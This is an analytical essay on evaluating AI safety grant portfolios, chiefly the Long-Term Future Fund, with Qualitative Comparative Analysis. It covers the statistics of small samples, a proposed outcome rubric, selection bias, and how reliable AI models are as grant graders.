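The fund belonged to EA Funds, which pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. Linch (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, says the fund aims to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially from advanced AI and pandemics, and to promote concern for the long-term future. The fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total, according to Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Sempere's 28 are about 3% of those grants.

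EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) lists five grants worth $95,500. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants worth $875,150, plus two that the managers recommended and private donors eventually funded. The total is 28 grants, although Sempere's dollar figures add up to $20,000 less than the fund's.

Going by the fund's descriptions, 13 of the 28 grants paid for technical alignment research, for training researchers or for explaining the subject to others. The rest included forecasting platforms, work on AI governance, a meeting on biological risks, and copies of a Harry Potter fan novel for winners of mathematics olympiads. A QCA of the alignment grants alone would have had 13 cases at most.

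Some of the cases also overlap, because four recipients got money in both rounds and so account for eight of the 28 grants. Two of the four were research organisations receiving general support, and nobody can tell which of an organisation's two grants paid for a particular result.

### How Sempere graded them

| Result | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
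| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Left out for a conflict of interest | 5 | $195,000 |

At least two years had passed since the grants. For each grantee, Sempere briefly searched Google and two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. He worked mostly without contacting anyone, partly to keep the cost down and partly to see how much a public search could reveal.

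Sempere published two gradings as examples. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere graded this grant as more successful than expected, but added that it probably matters more whether the videos produce researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, which is hard to measure. The other grant gave $50,000 to a community hub in Moscow. The organiser reported that the money kept the hub open until 2020, after which it became financially independent and moved its events online. Sempere graded this grant as successful as expected, relying largely on the organiser's account.

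Sempere withheld the rest of his gradings to protect the grantees. Most of them had probably taken a reasonable risk, the gradings were speculative, and a mistaken one could do a grantee a lot of harm. In *Measure is unceasing*, Sempere (2021) lists five options, from publishing every grading to publishing only the totals. He chose to publish the totals and two examples, which he considered the least risky option.

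The totals reveal slightly more than that, because three grants were not for whole thousands of dollars. If Sempere used the fund's published amounts, anyone with its list can work out the category of each of the three. But a handful of known results is not enough for a QCA, so no outsider can run one. A published truth table would reveal much more, because a row in a portfolio this small may describe a single person.

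### What QCA could have shown

If a grant counts as a success when it did as well as expected or better, 11 of the 17 graded grants succeeded and six failed. If a configuration is unrelated to the outcome, the probability that all m grants sharing it succeeded is C(11,m) ÷ C(17,m), the formula used earlier for randomly distributed successes. The probability that all m failed is C(6,m) ÷ C(17,m).

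| Grants sharing a configuration | Chance that all succeeded | Chance that all failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 11% |
| 3 | 24% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 14% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 3.7% | under 0.1% |

With a 5% limit, a configuration would need six grants with no failures before luck became an unlikely explanation for its success. Three grants with no successes would be enough to make luck an unlikely explanation for its failure.

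The rarer outcome is easier to study because each instance is more surprising. A grant picked at random from the 17 has a 65% chance of having succeeded and a 35% chance of having failed. The ratio between the chance of picking only successes and the chance of picking only failures grows with each further grant, since the probabilities multiply. The fund could therefore have learned more by asking what its disappointing grants had in common than what its successes did. This would have helped it avoid the kinds of grant that fail, but the remaining grants could still fail for other reasons.

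Even with two conditions, the four rows have an average of only 4.25 grants each. A row of four successes would occur by luck 14% of the time, though a row of four failures would be much better evidence. With three conditions, the average falls to about two grants per row, and even a row of two failures would occur by luck 11% of the time.

These figures apply to a single configuration chosen in advance. Two conditions allow eight terms, and dividing the 5% limit by eight raises the requirement to nine successes or five failures. A term would then have to cover nearly all the grants with one outcome and none with the other.

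Two rows that are unconvincing separately can be convincing when pooled. Suppose the two conditions are prior experience and whether the grantee was an organisation. If both rows with experienced grantees contain only successes, minimisation merges them into one term, "experienced", which would cover eight or nine grants if the rows were of average size. Eight grants picked at random would all be successes only 0.7% of the time.

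But a larger group is also more likely to include an exception. If experienced grantees had a 90% chance of success, all eight would succeed in only 43% of such portfolios. An analyst could allow exceptions by accepting a consistency of 0.75, which six successes out of eight would meet. But at least six of the eight would succeed by chance 37% of the time, because most of the grants succeeded anyway.

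The fund could also have defined success differently. If only the grants that did *better* than expected count as successes, six of the 17 succeeded, and three grants sharing a configuration are enough for success instead of failure. Sempere writes of a success rate of 30 to 40%, which fits this stricter definition (35%) better than the looser one (65%). Either cut-off is defensible, but the fund would have to choose one before seeing which gave a clearer pattern.

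### The six grants with no result

The calculations so far leave out the six grants with very little information, which is safe only if those six turned out much like the others. The success rate among all 23 grants would be 48% (11/23) if all six failed and 74% (17/23) if all six succeeded.

| The six unknown grants | Success rate | Chance that five sharing a configuration all succeeded | Chance that three sharing a configuration all failed |
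|---|---|---|---|
| left out | 65% | 7.5% | 2.9% |
| all failed | 48% | 1.4% | 12% |
| all succeeded | 74% | 18% | 1.1% |

The unknown grants could therefore reverse the advice about which outcome to study. If they all failed, failures would slightly outnumber successes, and three failures with the same configuration would no longer be convincing.

Sempere at first tended to assume that grants with no visible results had failed. After following up some of the grants, he found that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to judge. Missing results therefore cannot all be coded as failures, but his follow-up does not show how many of the six succeeded.

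The six grants averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the 17 that he graded. The difference comes mainly from one unrestricted donation of $150,000, which appears to be among the six because no other category's total could include it. The averages therefore don't show that larger grants were harder to trace.

Sempere also left out five grants because of conflicts of interest. They are unlikely to be a random selection, since he had some connection with the people or projects that received them. Including them widens the possible range to 39–79%.

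Someone with access to the private gradings could run the QCA on all 64 possible combinations of yes-or-no outcomes for the six unknown grants. A path that appeared in all 64 analyses would not depend on the missing results. If it appeared in only half of them, the fund would do better to ask the six grantees how their projects turned out.

### Expectations and value

A grade of "more successful than expected" depends on what was expected. A small training grant can exceed modest expectations, while an ambitious research project can fall short of its plan and still be much more valuable. In the two published examples, one grant greatly increased video views and the other kept a community hub open, but their grades do not show which did more to reduce the risks the fund focuses on.

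This can distort a QCA, because expectations depend on some of the same features an analyst would use as conditions. A grader usually expects more of an experienced researcher than of a beginner, so the beginner gets a higher grade for equally good work. This hides part of any advantage that experience gives.

Grading by value would bring a different problem, because Lundin expects most of the successor fund's grants to yield little or nothing and an occasional very large success to make up for the rest. This is the usual argument for what funders call hits-based giving. Sempere was intuitively disappointed by the success rate he found, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

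If one of the 17 grants produced most of the value, the yes-or-no outcome would not distinguish it from ten others. Changing the outcome to "produced a very large success" wouldn't solve this, because although each success is more informative when successes are rare, QCA still needs several to compare. With only one, the analyst can always find a configuration of conditions that fits it, whether or not those conditions contributed to the result.

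In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), the departing chair mentions seven public grantees that stood out as "great". Only one of them, Robert Miles, received money in the two rounds that Sempere reviewed. A list like this could help define the outcome for a later study, but it includes no failures for comparison.

### People who had done the work before

Sempere reports that grantees with past experience of the work they applied to do seemed to do "significantly better". Such experience could serve as a condition in a QCA, but he gives no counts, so readers cannot tell how strong the pattern was.

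A hypothetical example shows how much could depend on two grades. Suppose nine of the 17 grantees had experience, and eight of those nine succeeded, compared with three of the other eight. If experience made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If one experienced grantee were regraded as a failure and one inexperienced grantee as a success, the split would become seven of nine against four of eight, and the chance would rise to 25%. The consistency of experience as a sufficient condition would fall only from 0.89 to 0.78, still above a threshold of 0.75.

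The pattern is plausible, and the first Polish model also linked success to experience, but Sempere's method could have exaggerated it. People who have already worked in a field often have a website, a blog or a list of publications, so a brief search is more likely to find what they did next. A beginner's grant might be among the six unknown ones even if the work was equally good. Sempere also judged both experience and success himself, and someone who knows that a project went well may view the grantee's earlier work more favourably.

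He suggests that the pattern supports a model in which people do the work for free, show that they can do it, and get paid later. He notes that this has tradeoffs but doesn't list them. One is that many capable people can't afford to work unpaid. A fund that always required experience would also stop making the grants from which it could learn when beginners succeed, and in a QCA the truth table rows for beginners would become logical remainders.

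The fund's own write-ups could have supplied other conditions, such as the manager's confidence in a grant, a personal connection, or an endorsement by an outside researcher. In EA Funds' account of the April round, one manager describes a $10,000 training grant as probably the one he felt least confident about. Another manager had founded a company with one of the researchers he recommended. The managers recorded their reasons before anyone knew the results, so hindsight could not have influenced them. However, the write-ups differ widely in length, depending on how much time each manager had, so many grants would have missing scores.

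According to the same document, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organisation that was itself a grantee, were also to assess the quality of three grantees' work. These specialists' assessment would have been a better measure of the outcome than a web search, though for only three cases.

### What the fund has said since

Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done a review like his. The fund then grew much faster than its capacity to review past grants. According to the departing chair, it made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year from March 2022. Most of its managers had other jobs and worked on the fund for a few hours a week. The chair stopped requiring detailed payout reports and let some grantees stay out of public reports. Grants that the fund did not report publicly made up 11% of its recommended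 funding between January 2022 and April 2023. She thought it was worth giving up some transparency to make more good grants.

Outside scrutiny that year focused on how the fund chose its grants. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, examined the fund for *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*. It judged the basic selection process to be good and asked the fund to record its reasoning better and for more grants. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, including planning and correspondence, which left little time to trace what individual grantees had achieved.

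In 2024, a critic's post, *Review of Past Grants*, pointed out that a video game about AI safety showed no sign of existing almost two years after the fund granted $100,000 for it. The manager who had evaluated the application replied that the grant looked bad in retrospect and that he probably wouldn't make it again. According to another reply, grantees submit progress reports every six months. These reports could supply much of what Sempere's search missed, but grantees who want more money have a reason to present their work favourably.

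A fund manager said in the same discussion that better public retrospectives would be among his top priorities if he had more time. The fund had already commissioned some retrospective work but was unhappy with the results. One commenter proposed setting aside 2% of the grant money for an outside evaluator. At that rate, $60,000 would pay for a review of about three years of grants.

Some outcomes are public. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (2024) describes a student who used a grant to spend more time on research, produced several publications and got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to. Such detail is useful, but a few highlighted grants can't replace a record of the whole portfolio.

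In August 2026, the managers announced that they were closing the fund. They cited other opportunities and the legal difficulty of many unusual grants and said that several other funders now offered similar grants. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) attributes the fund's track record mostly to particular people's judgement and gives this as the main reason for not passing the name to a new team. It does not mention a retrospective evaluation. Neither the fund nor anyone else appears to have published one in 2025 or 2026, so Sempere's 17 gradings remain the only systematic public evidence on how its grants turned out.

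The closure makes a later review harder, because the people who remember why they made a grant are moving to other work. The progress reports will be much less useful if nobody can explain what the fund hoped the grants would achieve.

The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised quarterly public reports that include an impact assessment. Lundin said to expect the first before the end of 2026. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can says the new fund has agreed to an outside evaluation in early 2027. Its oldest grants will be only a few months old by then. Sempere waited at least two years and still found very little about six of the 23 grants he tried to grade.

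## How a larger set of alignment grants could be analysed

Sempere's 17 graded grants were too few to show much, but the Long-Term Future Fund made many more in later years. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants paid between January 2022 and April 2023, worth $12.16 million in total. Fifty-two grantees asked the fund not to publish a report on their grant, which leaves about 275 that an outsider could look up. Even the latest are now more than three and a half years old, so most of the projects have had time to produce something.

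### The portfolios that exist now

For the following eleven months, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, count another 141 grants.

A newer portfolio, the Alignment Project, consists entirely of alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs it with partners including OpenAI and Microsoft. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields from learning theory to economics. The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute first planned another round for summer 2026, but now considers a similar programme that year unlikely, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

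For other funders, the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for applicants and donors, gives best guesses of the number of public grants in 2025: 226 by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), 234 by Manifund, 89 by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and 27 by Schmidt Sciences.

| Portfolio | Grants | Money | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.2 million | reports on all but 52 |
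| Long-Term Future Fund, May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.4 million | a list, with some grants anonymous or missing |
| Alignment Project, first round | 60 | £27 million | a list of awardees |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 226 | $400 million | title, recipient, amount and date |
| Manifund, 2025 | 234 | $6 million | a public page for each grant |

The counts for Coefficient Giving and Manifund cover AI safety in general, including policy work and training programmes. When the Alignment Project launched in July 2025, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work the year before. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a red-teaming bootcamp and a policy fellowship alongside a research lab. An analyst would have to sort the lists by hand to find out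 how many comparable grants they contain.

Pooling the lists would also count some projects several times. Timaeus, an alignment research group, received money from Manifund, SFF and Coefficient Giving, so its success would be counted at least three times.

The Long-Term Future Fund's grants from 2022 and early 2023 look like the best place to start, because there are enough of them to analyse and they are old enough to grade. The Alignment Project has better records of how it chose its grants, but it announced the first ones in February 2026, so it is too early to grade them sensibly.

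### A design for one type of grant

*Qualitative Comparative Analysis as an Evaluation Tool* (Pattyn, Molenveld and Befani, 2018) describes the closest model for a study of this size, a QCA of two funds in Kenya and Tanzania that paid for investigative reporting. Hivos, the Dutch charity behind the funds, wanted to know when a story leads politicians, businesses or other powerful actors to respond. The evaluation ran from autumn 2013 to early 2015 and covered 43 of the 87 finished stories and programmes in Kenya and 217 of the 527 in Tanzania.

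Its outcome scale is worth copying, but its list of ten conditions isn't. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 configurations, so a single table using all of them would leave at least 981 configurations without a Kenyan case. By the calculation used earlier for coin-toss data, about 64% of random data sets of that size would have no contradictions. One of the conditions, a strong echo in other media, happens only after publication. It may help explain why officials responded, but the funds could not have used it to choose which stories to support.

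An alignment funder should begin with one type of grant, such as stipends for individuals to do alignment research for six to twelve months. The Long-Term Future Fund also paid $1,500 for computing time and $99,330 for a group that maintains websites, and "prior experience" means something different for each type of grant. Befani's requirements for the method include comparable cases with consistently available data. Limiting the analysis to one type leaves fewer cases, and the published totals don't show how many of the 275 grants would remain.

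The **outcome rubric** has to exist before anyone opens a file. Pattyn and colleagues used four degrees of membership, which translate fairly easily:

| Membership | The journalism funds | A possible version for research stipends |
|---|---|---|
| Fully in | the actor explains itself and takes structural action | another research group has used or extended the result |
| More in than out | the actor explains itself and acts, but leaves the structural problem alone | the grantee has answered the research question in public, even if the answer is negative |
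| More out than in | the actor explains itself but does nothing | the grantee has finished something, but it doesn't answer the question |
| Fully out | no response | the grantee has nothing to show |

Graders would apply this to every grant at the same interval after its money ran out, say two years. They should ask grantees for unpublished work before giving the lowest score, since Sempere found that some had results he had missed.

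For example, the $1,500 grant would be at least "more in than out" under the rubric, because it answered its research question, even though the result was negative. Its recipient published a benchmark for how well models generalise in following instructions, and found that reward models (models trained to score other models' answers) do not inherently learn to judge whether an answer follows instructions.

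Two graders could check whether another group has used or extended the funded work. This is an imperfect measure of the work's value, but experts may not agree on value at all. The *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* describe work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding interpretable features inside a model, as among the most meaningful safety advances of 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft strongly objected that Anthropic's work on the technique was much more valuable than the independent work the fund had supported. The fund manager who wrote the description said he lacked the expertise to settle the matter.

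Next come **three or four conditions known at the time of the award**. The invented portfolio's conditions need only a small change:

- The grantee had already published research of the same kind.
- The application named an experienced mentor who had agreed to help.
- The application described a test that would show within three months whether the approach was working.
- One fund manager strongly favoured the grant while the others were lukewarm.

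The third replaces "fast feedback", which a funder can't observe in advance. The fourth would test the fund's practice of leaning towards grants that excite one manager, on the theory that these are more likely to produce very large successes than grants everyone mildly likes. An outsider couldn't score this condition without the managers' votes, and three conditions are easier to support than four.

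Two graders should then score the outcome without seeing the conditions, while someone else scores the conditions from the original application. The graders are unlikely to be completely blind, because the field is small and they will recognise well-known papers and their authors. Removing names and applications from the file still prevents them from checking whether a project had a mentor before scoring its outcome.

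A recent experiment is relevant to how two graders could be used. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), four experienced AI safety researchers scored each group of research proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Agreement between people from different pairs rose from 53% for the first scores to 68% for revised preferences that the rater held with strong confidence. Some of the first disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others came from misreading the proposal.

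The graders of a grant portfolio should therefore grade separately first, discuss their grades, and keep the grades from both before and after the discussion. They should not copy the confidence filter. Baig and colleagues could discard doubtful comparisons because they wanted a clean test set, but a funder that discards doubtful grants may remove most of its middling results and make every pattern look neater.

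Before the analysis, the funder should also write down its thresholds, how it will treat missing scores, and which robustness checks it will run. These should include a rerun with each grader's first grades and another with shuffled outcomes.

This conflicts with the usual practice of revising a model to resolve contradictory rows, which Pattyn and colleagues recommend. Befani notes that evaluators can't easily predict how many rounds of revision this will take. The revisions may improve the model, but a model adjusted until it fits can't count as tested. The funder could revise freely on the grants up to April 2023 and then apply the final version, unchanged, to comparable grants from the next eleven months.

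The last step is **close study of individual grants**. Befani suggests combining QCA with process tracing. If mentored grantees did well, the analyst would pick a typical success and look for evidence that the mentor changed something, such as a progress report that describes an abandoned plan. If the mentor and grantee met only once, mentoring probably isn't the explanation. Grants whose outcomes differed from most others in their row deserve the same attention.

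### How many grants the design needs

If half of all grants succeed and a configuration makes no difference, the probability that five grants with that configuration all succeed is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. Three conditions produce a truth table with eight rows, so putting five grants in every row requires 40 grants. Four conditions produce 16 rows and require 80 grants.

These numbers are enough for a row the funder singled out in advance. They are too small for a funder that inspects the whole table and reports whatever looks good:

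| Grants in every row | One chosen row is all successes by luck | At least one of 8 rows is | At least one of 16 rows is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 22% | 40% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

To keep the risk below 5% across the table, the funder would need 64 grants for three conditions and 144 for four.

Real grants also aren't spread evenly across the rows. Suppose each of three conditions is present in half the grants, independently of the others. With 40 grants, any given row has only a 57% chance of holding five or more. A set needs nearly 90 grants to have a 90% chance of at least five in every one of the eight rows. The problem is much worse when the conditions are common. If each is present in 80% of grants, only one grant in 125 will have none of them, so even a set of 275 grants would have only about two in that row.

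This rule is stricter than common practice, where analysts may accept a row with one or two cases if its consistency is high enough. Such a row can describe past grants but is a poor guide to future ones. However, the stricter rule would often make the funder miss a good configuration, because one with a true success rate of 90% will produce five successes out of five only 59% of the time.

### What funded grants leave out

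A funder's records contain only the applicants it chose, and choosing applicants for certain features can hide the effect of those features. Suppose half of all applicants are experienced and, independently, half have a strong plan. Those with both would succeed 90% of the time, those with one 50%, and those with neither 10%. Among all applicants, experience raises the success rate from 30% to 70%.

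Now suppose the fund supports every applicant who has experience or a strong plan, and rejects the rest. Experienced grantees still succeed 70% of the time, but inexperienced ones now succeed 50% of the time because they all have strong plans. The apparent benefit of experience has fallen from 40 percentage points to 20, although experience matters as much as before.

A truth table with both conditions would avoid this mistake, since each row groups cases with the same combination of conditions. The row for applicants with neither would be a logical remainder, because the fund's own rule left it without cases. The problem remains if the fund selected on something nobody recorded. The Alignment Project is better placed than most, because its staff assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. Those assessments could serve as conditions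 if the institute kept them in a usable form.

A fund's standards also change. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 50% of the applications that survived an initial screening in the first period, but 24% in the second. It raised its bar at the end of 2022 and again during 2023, when it was short of money. Grantees without experience probably had to impress the managers more in other ways in the second period than in the first. The later grants would therefore be a harder test of a model built on the earlier ones, and a failure would be harder to interpret.

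Rejected applicants can serve as an imperfect comparison group. The Alignment Project shortlisted 41 proposals that it did not fund in its first 60 awards. In two or three years, graders could apply the same rubric to those teams. If experienced applicants did equally well without a grant, the success of experienced grantees would be weak evidence that the money helped. The comparison is limited because reviewers judged the 41 proposals weaker and some of the teams will have found money elsewhere.

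### Grants that share people

The calculation assumes that grants succeed or fail independently, but in a small field one mentor may advise several grantees, and one person may receive several grants. If the five grants in a truth table row come from two groups whose members succeed or fail together, the chance that all five succeed by luck is 25% instead of 3%.

The ties can also form after the award. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) describes two grants made in July 2023, one to a researcher and one to Neuronpedia, which was then planning a game. The two recipients later built widely used interpretability tools together, so a grader would credit both grants with partly the same result. Manifund also reports that many of the people who chose its grants in 2025 had begun as its grantees.

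An analyst can count each person once and then repeat the analysis without each mentor's grantees in turn. If a path disappears when one mentor's grantees are left out, the finding may be about that mentor, and a funder can't apply it to other mentors' grantees.

### Waiting for results while the field changes

Timaeus began in August 2023 as a six-month project. In June 2026 it announced a merger into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. A review after one year would have found a promising small group. The rubric for research stipends would work badly here at any point, because it grades a research result and the main result was an organisation.

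If graders wait longer to assess grants, they can see more of the results, but their findings may apply less well to new grants. The Long-Term Future Fund decided to apply a stricter standard to new grants in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how models work internally) because other funders and employers had moved into the area. A configuration that succeeded in 2022 might therefore still produce good papers but add less to what others would have done anyway. The work has also changed. *rTaste* (2026), a study of AI research agents, cites reports from leading laboratories that agents write much of their code, so a condition such as "can program well" probably distinguished between grantees better in 2022 than it would now.

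The funder can grade the same grants at two years and again at four. If the paths to success stay the same, the two-year grades are good enough for choosing the next round of grants. If the paths change, the two-year grades were measuring how quickly grants produced results.

### Rare large successes

A yes-or-no outcome counts Timaeus and a competent short paper as one success each. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) makes the opposite case, that this one grant was worth more than everything else the programme spent. The estimate treats donations as if they were shares in a company:

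1. Donors gave Timaeus $599,700 in 2023, of which $143,000 came through Manifund.
2. Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit for Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million.
3. That is 53 times what donors gave in 2023, so the $143,000 is now "worth" $7.6 million.

Manifund's total regranting budget until then was $5.2 million. The comparison depends on the 20% figure, which Manifund considers conservative. Below about 14%, the grant would no longer cover the rest of the budget. A bigger objection is that the estimate measures later fundraising rather than whether the research makes AI safer. A large grant from an informed funder is some evidence that it does, but Resolution had only just received the money.

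Even so, a few grants could easily account for most of a portfolio's value, and QCA is poorly suited to explaining them. If 80% of grants have a feature that is unrelated to success, there is a 51% chance that three large successes will all have it (0.8³). With ten such independent features, the three would almost certainly share at least one. For a single feature, the chance that every large success has it would fall below 5% only with 14 or more large successes.

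Manifund's list of its best grants doesn't show whether early funding makes success more likely. Several of the grants gave a project its first money, but Richardson (2025) explains in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that the programme looks for early-stage projects. If most of its failed grants also went to such projects, early funding would not explain why the best grants succeeded.

A feature found in about half the portfolio is more informative. Suppose a fund has made 300 grants, one manager was especially keen on half of them, and six became large successes. If all six came from that half, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that result only about 1.6% of the time. The Long-Term Future Fund could test its policy on enthusiastic managers this way, without any minimisation, provided it defines a large success before looking at the votes. To learn why a grant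 did so well, it would have to compare that grant with a few others that looked similar when the managers approved them.

### AI models as graders

Having two people grade a hundred files is expensive, so a funder may want to use an AI model instead. The best direct evidence on how well this would work comes from TASTE, in which a model sees two AI safety proposals and must pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The final test has 92 pairs, all with clear differences in score. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored within two standard deviations of chance.

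Even the 60% is uncertain. Random guessing would match 55 or more of the 92 labels about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. The same model scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with humans, but warn that the small number of pairs makes it hard to compare models. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, so the test may understate the ability of both.

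The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, the older open model LLaMA-3.3-70B caught 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. With a harsher prompt, it caught 55.6% but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

In a portfolio of 40 grants, half of them failures, a model given the first prompt would grade 39 as successes, leaving almost no failures to compare them with. With the second prompt, it would misgrade about 14. If a truth-table row contained five real successes, the second prompt would lead the model to grade all five as successes only 23% of the time. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but a funder should fix the prompt in advance and test it on grants that people have already graded.

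In *rTaste*, agents were worse at judging their own experiments than at proposing them, but *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) found that a model trained on citations could judge the likely impact of papers from later years and unfamiliar fields. The model kept its advantage when the papers being compared had similar authors, institutions, dates and topics. But citations would miss much of the useful work that alignment grants fund, such as software, training and private advice to laboratories.

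Grading a finished grant is also in some ways easier than judging a proposal, because the model doesn't have to predict whether the idea will work if it can find out what happened. Manifund asked Claude to rank its past grants and adopted six of the top eight as its own list of best grants. This is at most mild evidence that Claude can grade grants well, because the person choosing had already seen the ranking, and famous successes are easy to find. QCA depends just as much on telling modest successes from failures, and there is less information about those.

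For now, models seem most useful for gathering evidence. A model could search for each grantee's papers and code, find out who has used them, and attach the evidence to each rubric question, leaving two people to decide the grade. If a funder wants a model to assign some grades, it should have people regrade a random sample. A sample of 30 files would give only a rough idea of the error rate. If three of the grades were wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

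### Simpler choices

Much of the design's value comes before any QCA. Once a funder has consistent grades and three recorded conditions, it can publish a truth table with the number of successes and failures in each row, without minimising it. Readers could then see, for example, that one row has nine successes out of ten and another has one out of one. Nobody would need to make assumptions about empty rows or choose between three solutions. Minimisation helps when several rows with many grants have similar results and a shorter rule would be easier to use, but a table of eight rows already fits on half a page.

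With a dozen comparable grants, comparing cases directly is usually better than either. The funder can pair a success with a failure that looked similar at the start, then use progress reports and interviews to look for what went differently. This can uncover causes that nobody had thought to record as conditions, but it can't show how common those causes are.

**Regression** suits a large portfolio and a question about one feature. An analyst needs roughly 90 mentored grants and 90 others to have an 80% chance of detecting that mentoring raises the success rate from 50% to 70%. The Long-Term Future Fund's larger set might contain that many if the funder includes several types of grant, which would require adjusting for the differences between them. With 20 mentored grants and 20 others, the analyst could reliably detect only a rise from 50% to nearly 90%.

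Testing combinations takes many more grants. To find out whether mentoring helps beginners 20 points more than it helps experienced researchers, the analyst needs about four times as many grants, or some 700, which is more than the Long-Term Future Fund paid in both periods together. A truth table that lists the number of grants in each row shows this shortage of evidence, though QCA doesn't remove it. A funder with 60 comparable grants could examine a few combinations it already has reason to think matter, and use the same table to choose which kinds of applicant to fund next, to add cases to rows that have few.
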